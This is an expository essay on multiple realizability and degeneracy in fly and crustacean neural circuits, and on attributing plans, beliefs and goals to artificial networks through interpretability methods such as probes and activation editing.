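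A rarer difference may affect memory. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* (2023) reports that a group of neurons in the central complex sends fibres to only the right side of a pair of small structures in about 95 per cent of wild-type flies, and to both sides in the rest. Disrupting the genetic pathway that produces the asymmetry impaired long-term memory.

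### Different settings that produce the same rhythm

Circuits with different structures or parameter settings can perform the same function, a property called degeneracy. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* (2016) distinguishes degeneracy from redundancy, in which identical parts do the same job.

The best-known example is a small circuit in crabs and lobsters that produces a repeating three-part rhythm, which moves part of the stomach. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different neuron properties and synapse strengths. They found that very different settings could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of simulated circuits that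 all had the same firing order, although seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of the allowed range.

The circuit also varies among living crustaceans. Marder (2018), in an abstract for the 27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting, reports that many of its important properties vary two- to sixfold. The rhythm is robust to large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity. Extreme changes make it break down in ways that reveal the underlying differences between animals.

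There is less evidence of degeneracy in insects. The two females' Kenyon cells are a possible example, but nobody can now test whether those flies learned odours equally well. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* (2025) reports occasional oddities among more than 6,000 fly brains. In one brain, a neuron crossed to the wrong side but still reached the correct area there. Another had two copies of a neuron that normally occurs once on each side. The images don't show whether these flies behaved normally.

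In *Imprecision in Vision*, Wernet and Silies (2026) note that cells of the same type in the fly's visual system differ in their partners and relative numbers of synapses. They suggest that such cells usually carry out somewhat different computations. If so, part of this variation isn't degeneracy, because the function varies along with the wiring.

### Hunger in an octopus and a mammal

Hilary Putnam used hunger to argue against the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), he pointed out that an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry. If their hunger corresponds to different physical states, then hunger can't be identical with either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that identity theorists meant their theory to cover every mental state, so a single counterexample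 would refute it.

Multiple realisability is the claim that different physical states can realise the same psychological state. Fodor used it to defend the autonomy of psychology. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the strongest versions of autonomy imply that cognitive science should not look to neuroscience for guidance.

Kim replied with a dilemma in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). His example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If we had tested only jadeite, we would have no reason to expect the results to hold for nephrite. If hunger is a similar mixture, we can learn little about some hungry animals from experiments on others, and hunger is a poor category for science. If the results carry over, the underlying states must have something in common that explains why, and we could then reduce hunger to that common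 feature, at least within a species.

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) think that Putnam's example depends on describing minds and brains at different levels of detail. We have to ignore large differences in how an octopus and a human look for food and eat to say that both are hungry, but we have to attend to details to say that their brain states differ. Neuroscientists often classify parts of different brains as the same despite individual differences. If we use the same level of detail for hunger and the brain, the two species may be alike in both at a coarse level and differ in both at a fine one.

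Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), add that only some physical differences count towards multiple realisation. Painting a corkscrew red doesn't make it a different realisation, because its colour plays no part in removing corks. A corkscrew with two levers does differ relevantly from one that the user simply pulls. They also exclude differences that merely correspond to variation in the function itself. Longer levers may make one corkscrew work faster than another, but they don't amount to a new way of removing corks.

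Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, denies that neuroscience counts against multiple realization. She argues that neuroscientists developed a biological version of the idea, degeneracy, because their findings did not fit the assumption that each function has exactly one structure. Weiskopf (2011), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, compares early vision in different species and argues that different mechanisms can produce the same functional properties. He denies that this conclusion depends on arbitrarily coarse descriptions.

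### Applying these tests to flies

Most of the variation between the mapped brains fails Polger and Shapiro's test. Much of it may be measurement error, and much of the rest involves weak connections with no known effect on how the fly produces its behaviour. Schlegel and colleagues caution that some weak connections may still matter, but until someone shows that they do, it makes more sense to treat this variation as noise within one mechanism than as a different realisation of the same state.

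Variation in the dorsal cluster neurons is not an example of multiple realization either, but for a different reason. It affects behaviour only by changing how straight a path the flies walk. At a coarse level, all the flies head for the stripes and use the same kinds of visual neuron, while at a finer level both their wiring and their paths differ. Bechtel and Mundale's account fits this case well. The differences between males and females in the response to song are also not multiple realizations of one state, because the same song leads to different behaviour in each sex.

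The Kenyon cells are a better candidate. They seem to do the same job in both females, and the number of odour signals each cell samples affects how they do it. Figdor could reasonably call this degeneracy. But both brains use the same procedure, in which many cells each sample a few odour signals and a large inhibitory neuron limits their activity. Each cell samples fewer signals when there are more cells, and this one rule covers both females and would cover a third with an intermediate number of cells. It therefore seems better to describe this as one mechanism with an adjustable setting.

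The crustacean circuits make a stronger case for degeneracy, because many combinations of settings produce the same rhythm. But they also illustrate Kim's worry, since the shared description works only in conditions where the underlying differences don't matter. Somebody who knew only that two crabs had the same rhythm could predict how both would cope with moderate warming, but not how each rhythm would fail in extreme heat.

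Comparing insect species may provide a clearer example than comparing individual flies. Ioannis Pisokas, Stanley Heinze and Barbara Webb modelled the compass circuits of the fruit fly and the locust in *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (2020). Both circuits could keep track of a heading, although their connections differ. The fly's circuit responded faster to turns, while the locust's coped better with noise. The difference in wiring is relevant to how the circuits work, so this case is closer to what Polger and Shapiro require. They could still object that the circuits don't do exactly the same job, because they perform differently.

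### Hunger and goals that hold across flies

Hunger seems to have much the same neural basis in different fruit flies. Jourjine and colleagues could study the ISNs, four neurons through which hunger increases sugar intake, in many flies because the same genetic tools label them in each one. The generalisation that hungry flies eat more sugar therefore holds across individuals partly because they share a mechanism. This fits the horn of Kim's dilemma on which reduction within a species remains possible. The shared mechanism doesn't show that everything we call hunger is one state, since other pathways change the fly's sense of smell and tolerance of bitterness.

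The neurons that carry the goal signal also recur across brains. Schlegel and colleagues re-sorted the group that includes the FC2 neurons, using only their connections in the three half-brains. They found seven types. Five each matched a single earlier type, and two combined several. Neurons that run across the fan-shaped body, some of which provide input to FC2, were harder to classify. They formed 114 types instead of the hemibrain's 146, and a third of the matches mixed neurons from several earlier types. We can therefore compare the goal signal across flies with more confidence than we can compare all the inputs that might set it.

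One difference between flies looks more like multiple realizability. Each fly's compass has its own alignment, so two flies that keep the bar at the same angle may have their FC2 bumps in different columns. The rule "activity in this column makes the fly keep the bar on its left" may therefore be true of one fly and false of another, while "the fly turns towards its goal direction" is true of both. This is why a general explanation shouldn't depend on which column is active.

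But a mechanistic explanation can be general too. In both flies, the PFL3 cells turn the fly according to the mismatch between the heading and goal bumps. This explanation covers different alignments, small differences in wiring and any goal direction. Like a proportional cause, it leaves out surplus detail, which here includes most of one fly's connectome. Individual variation is therefore a good objection to explaining behaviour by listing every connection in one fly, but not to explaining it by a mechanism that flies share.

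The fact that belief-desire explanation applies to flies whose brains differ doesn't make it indispensable. Even a convincing case of multiple realizability wouldn't make neuroscience irrelevant to psychology. By studying crustacean circuits, researchers discovered that different circuits produce the same rhythm, and they needed to know how the circuits differed to explain why the rhythms fail in different ways.

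Experimenters could look for similar hidden differences in flies. They could choose flies that keep a bearing equally well, gradually warm them, and record the heading and goal signals as their steering deteriorates. The goal signal might drift in some flies, but stay steady in others whose steering cells stop responding to it. In that case, "the fly is keeping to its goal" would describe all of them equally well at normal temperatures, but experimenters would need to know about a particular fly's circuit to predict how its steering would fail.

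## Attributing goals to artificial neural networks that can be fully inspected

Testing whether a fly has a goal is difficult partly because nobody can watch its whole brain at once. An artificial neural network, by contrast, can be fully inspected. It consists of simple units linked by numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network performs some task. Anyone with the weights can read them all, record every unit at every step, and rerun the same step with a single number changed. If belief-desire explanations are hard to test in flies only because data are missing, they should be much easier to test in artificial networks.

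### What researchers can see in each system

| | Artificial network | Fruit fly |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | all of them, exactly | nearly all strong ones, fewer of the weak ones |
| Strength and sign of a connection | stored as a number | estimated from synapse counts and predicted transmitters |
| Activity | every unit at every step | some of the neurons, for part of the time |
| Repeating an experiment | identical copy, same starting state | another trial or another fly |
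| Inputs | everything the network receives | sights and smells, but only some of the body's own signals |
| Kinds of part | researchers have to discover useful groupings | thousands of named cell types |
| The same part in another individual | usually no obvious counterpart after retraining | usually easy to find |
| Origin | researchers can save every stage of training | biologists infer it from related species and ways of life |

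The fly has advantages too. FC2 neurons have the same name and roughly the same position in every fly, so laboratories can use each other's results to decide where to look. Related species also provide evidence about function. The Transmitter's *Cross-species connectome comparison shows uneven olfactory circuit evolution in flies* describes two species that have the same number and types of neurons but differ in their wiring. These differences may have helped them develop different preferences for odours.

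Complete access to an artificial network also requires its weights. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude language models, so outsiders can't repeat its experiments on the same networks.

### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Neuroscientists debated how much a complete connectome would explain long before they had one for an adult fly. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2012 debate in which Sebastian Seung argued that connectomes could reveal the brain's computations. J. Anthony Movshon replied that the relationship between structure and function was less straightforward.

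Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, addressed the question using a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip and traced the wiring between 3,510 of its transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing. A simulation built from this map runs old video games. Jonas and Kording studied it as if it were a brain, treating *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours.

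They disabled the transistors one at a time, by holding each permanently on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two of them, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Even those 186 are not specialised for a game, because the chip's transistors form general-purpose circuits, such as adders, which add two numbers. A game presumably fails when its start-up depends on the broken circuit.

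Other methods were misleading too. Some transistors' activity was closely related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five examples Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting brightness. When they looked for patterns across all the transistors, they found signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information.

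Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that the results provoked a strong reaction among neuroscientists. An obvious objection is that brains aren't chips, and Jonas and Kording themselves urge caution about generalising between the two. They also simulated only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, so the "behaviours" were very limited. Still, the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, since it has one type of transistor and no randomness.

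A better reply is that neuroscientists can do more than remove one part at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares neuroscience with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how artificial networks work inside. In one example, as a mouse prepares to move, the activity of neurons on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the mouse had to act. Each side can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which a list of necessary neurons would not have shown.

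*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) claims that AI interpretability repeats the mistake Jonas and Kording exposed, by mapping correlations in systems that nobody has understood. This criticism is fair to methods that only read activity, but less fair to activation patching, which the paper also criticises, because this method replaces activity in a running network and observes the effect.

Jonas and Kording give a more helpful diagnosis, that they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them. A hypothesis about what the chip does would have helped them choose experiments, much as assuming that the optic lobe detects motion helped modellers predict its neurons' activity. The simulation already predicted every state of the chip, so understanding in this sense involves more than prediction. In a 2026 essay, Jain and Lichtman suggest that AI will help create a new, function-based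 definition of what it means to understand the brain.

### Finding and changing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, began with a hypothesis of this kind. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from 250 million steps of play, without an explicit model of the game to plan with.

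Bush and colleagues reasoned that a network that plans should represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each value is up, down, left, right or never. The researchers found the correct values by letting the network finish the game and seeing what it did.

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Call these numbers **g**. To read the plan from them, the researchers trained a linear probe, which has a separate list of 32 weights, **w**ₖ, for each answer *k*. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to get a score:

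*l*ₖ = **w**ₖ · **g**

The probe's reading is the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights, a probe can hardly compute a plan itself, and probes that received the bare board instead of the network's activity did far worse. The readings also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The network seems to have used these rounds to improve its plan.

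To change the plan, Bush and colleagues added an answer's weights to the network's activity at a chosen square:

**g** ← **g** + **w**ₖ

This raises the probe's score for answer *k* by **w**ₖ · **w**ₖ, which is always positive, but the higher score does not guarantee that the network will act on the new plan.

The researchers designed 200 levels in which the player can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box can reach its target by either kind of route. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. At every step, they added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the direction of the long route at its start, until the player or the box had gone that way. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar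 overall size.

| Layer changed | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, though their success varied greatly between sets. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance on the short route can make the network avoid it. This makes the 56.2 per cent for boxes in the first layer less impressive, but the results for the third layer are strong evidence that the network uses these states to choose its route.

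This experiment resembles the one in which Mussells Pires and colleagues moved the FC2 bump with a laser, though neither paper makes the comparison. In both, researchers hypothesised what a state stood for, gave that state a new value, and found that behaviour changed to match. But the laser changed where the fly was heading, whereas Bush and colleagues changed only the network's route, and it still put all the boxes on their targets.

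An earlier experiment came closer to moving a goal. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network trained to find cheese in a maze. They identified eleven groups of units that tracked the cheese's position, and partly controlled where the network went by editing their activity.

Bush and colleagues also require a planner to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence that the network does this is weaker, and consists mainly of examples in which the decoded plan follows an unworkable route and then changes. They also found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a simplified version of *Pac-Man*, but they leave open whether such networks can learn to plan in other kinds of environment.

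### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, so it is less obvious that it plans. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. They used "features", patterns extracted from the model's activity by a second network, because these are easier to interpret than single units.

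*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the main example. A language model had to add a rhyming line to "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its line ended with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", it ended with "a powerful habit". Features for possible rhymes were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

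*Detecting and Characterizing Planning* counts a model as planning only if the planned word also influences the words leading up to it. A different last word isn't enough, because a model that improvises might write most of the line before looking for a rhyme, and the "rabbit" features might affect only that final choice. In this example the earlier words did change, from "starving" to "powerful".

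*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this more systematically by changing the rhyme features in several models and measuring how soon the new line departed from the original one. The researchers used the changes caused by choosing words with some randomness as a baseline. Changing the features altered the intermediate words more than randomness did in models with 8 and 14 billion weights, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, which reports closely related work, found that models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

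*What's the plan?* (2026) compares language models on measures of planning and describes planning circuits similar to those in Haiku, so the original finding doesn't seem limited to one model. But planning appears to increase with model size, so these results are a poor guide to how far ahead the largest current models plan.

Like the fly's goal direction, the planned rhyme resembles an intention more than a desire. It specifies how the line will end, but the experiments don't show that the model would pursue the same goal by other means.

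### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to read a network's beliefs and goals from its internal states. He calls this propositional interpretability, because beliefs and desires are attitudes to propositions, such as the proposition that it is hot outside. Researchers would have to identify whole propositions as well as concepts, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They would also have to identify the network's attitude to each proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start a war.

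Chalmers's long-term aim is to produce a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers builds on a thought experiment by David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how one could work out from them what Karl believes and wants. Nobody knows this much about a person, but Chalmers points out that researchers come close to knowing it about an AI system.

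Existing methods fall well short of a thought log. In one experiment Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a language model so that it said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when completing a sentence about a tower in Rome. The edit doesn't seem to have given it a belief it could use generally. Chalmers finds better evidence in a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers could use a probe to read which pieces were on which squares, and when they changed the network's representation of a square, it made moves that suited the altered board.

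Chalmers doubts that probes for beliefs will easily extend to goals, because researchers need to know the right answers to train a probe. Bush and colleagues solved this problem for plans by using the network's later behaviour as the right answer. Their solution wouldn't work for a goal the network has but never gets the chance to pursue.

Some philosophers will object that AI systems have no beliefs because they have no minds. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. The Sokoban network's plan clearly counts as a generalised attitude, but so does a thermostat's target temperature. Finding such attitudes in a network therefore doesn't settle whether it has desires in a fuller sense.

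Another objection is that beliefs and desires aren't needed to explain a network because its algorithm determines everything it does. Chalmers accepts that the algorithm often predicts behaviour better. He replies that an algorithmic explanation may be too complicated for people to follow, doesn't explain why the system acted, and may miss generalisations. The first point is about human limitations, and the second assumes that the system has reasons. The third is the most useful because researchers can test whether an attitude read from the network in one situation predicts what it does in others.

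*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a problem that it traces to the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit everything a system does, even assuming it is rational. A thought log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this is especially troublesome for language models. If observers know what an agent wants, they can often infer its beliefs from its actions, but with a language model they are frequently unsure of both its desires and its beliefs.

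When the network in the Sokoban experiment takes the long route, one could say either that it believes the short route is blocked and still wants to finish quickly, or that it knows the short route is open but intends to avoid it. To help decide between these interpretations, researchers could add the weights for "the player will never step here" to a target square. The player can push a box onto a target without stepping on it, so a network that only intended to stay off the square could still deliver a box there, but a network that believed the square was a wall should not try. Researchers can rule out the interpretations that matter to them in this way, though Quine might reply that some rival interpretation would survive any such test.

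*Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* argues that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, and so rejects the search for beliefs in deep architecture. On that view, a probe could at best help to predict what a system would do, and the predicted behaviour would make the attribution true. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* also gives behaviour an essential role, as its title indicates. In practice, Bush and colleagues relied on behaviour both to train their probes and to judge whether an intervention had worked.

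### Methods that carry over from flies, and some that don't

Hu and colleagues warn that a network's activity can contain information that the network doesn't use. Language models, for example, can encode properties of language that their task doesn't require. A probe may therefore accurately read information that has no effect on behaviour. A sufficiently powerful probe may also compute the answer itself, just as trained layers can account for most of the performance when a connectome plays a video game. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by using small probes and comparing them with probes that were given only the board. Their random weights, like the rewired brains in the fly simulations, showed how much an arbitrary alternative could achieve.

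Deleting part of a brain or an artificial network can mislead researchers. Hu and colleagues report that silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song immediately, whereas permanent damage to the same region has only a temporary effect. In language models, later parts can partly compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. Moving a goal therefore seems to be a better test than deleting it, because general damage might stop a fly or a network from reaching its goal but is unlikely to send it to the place the experimenter chose.

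Other methods are harder to apply to artificial networks. Experimenters can change what a fly needs by starving it, but the Sokoban network has the same task in every game. To test for a desire that varies with need, researchers would have to train a different network, perhaps one whose player sometimes runs low on fuel and has to collect it before moving boxes.

The argument that FC2 activity represents a direction relied partly on natural selection. Training could play a similar role for the Sokoban network, because it rewarded the network for solving the puzzles. This is less clear for a language model that first learned to predict text. Chalmers asks whether such a model's attitudes would be mainly about words or also about the world, and he thinks it can represent at least the structure of the world.

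Researchers also can't rely on finding the same parts in another artificial network. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that features extracted in separate training runs can differ even when the larger patterns they belong to are similar, and that a procedure can stay much the same while the components that carry it out change. Therefore, although a general claim about how flies steer can name the cells involved, general claims about how artificial networks plan will probably have to describe procedures.
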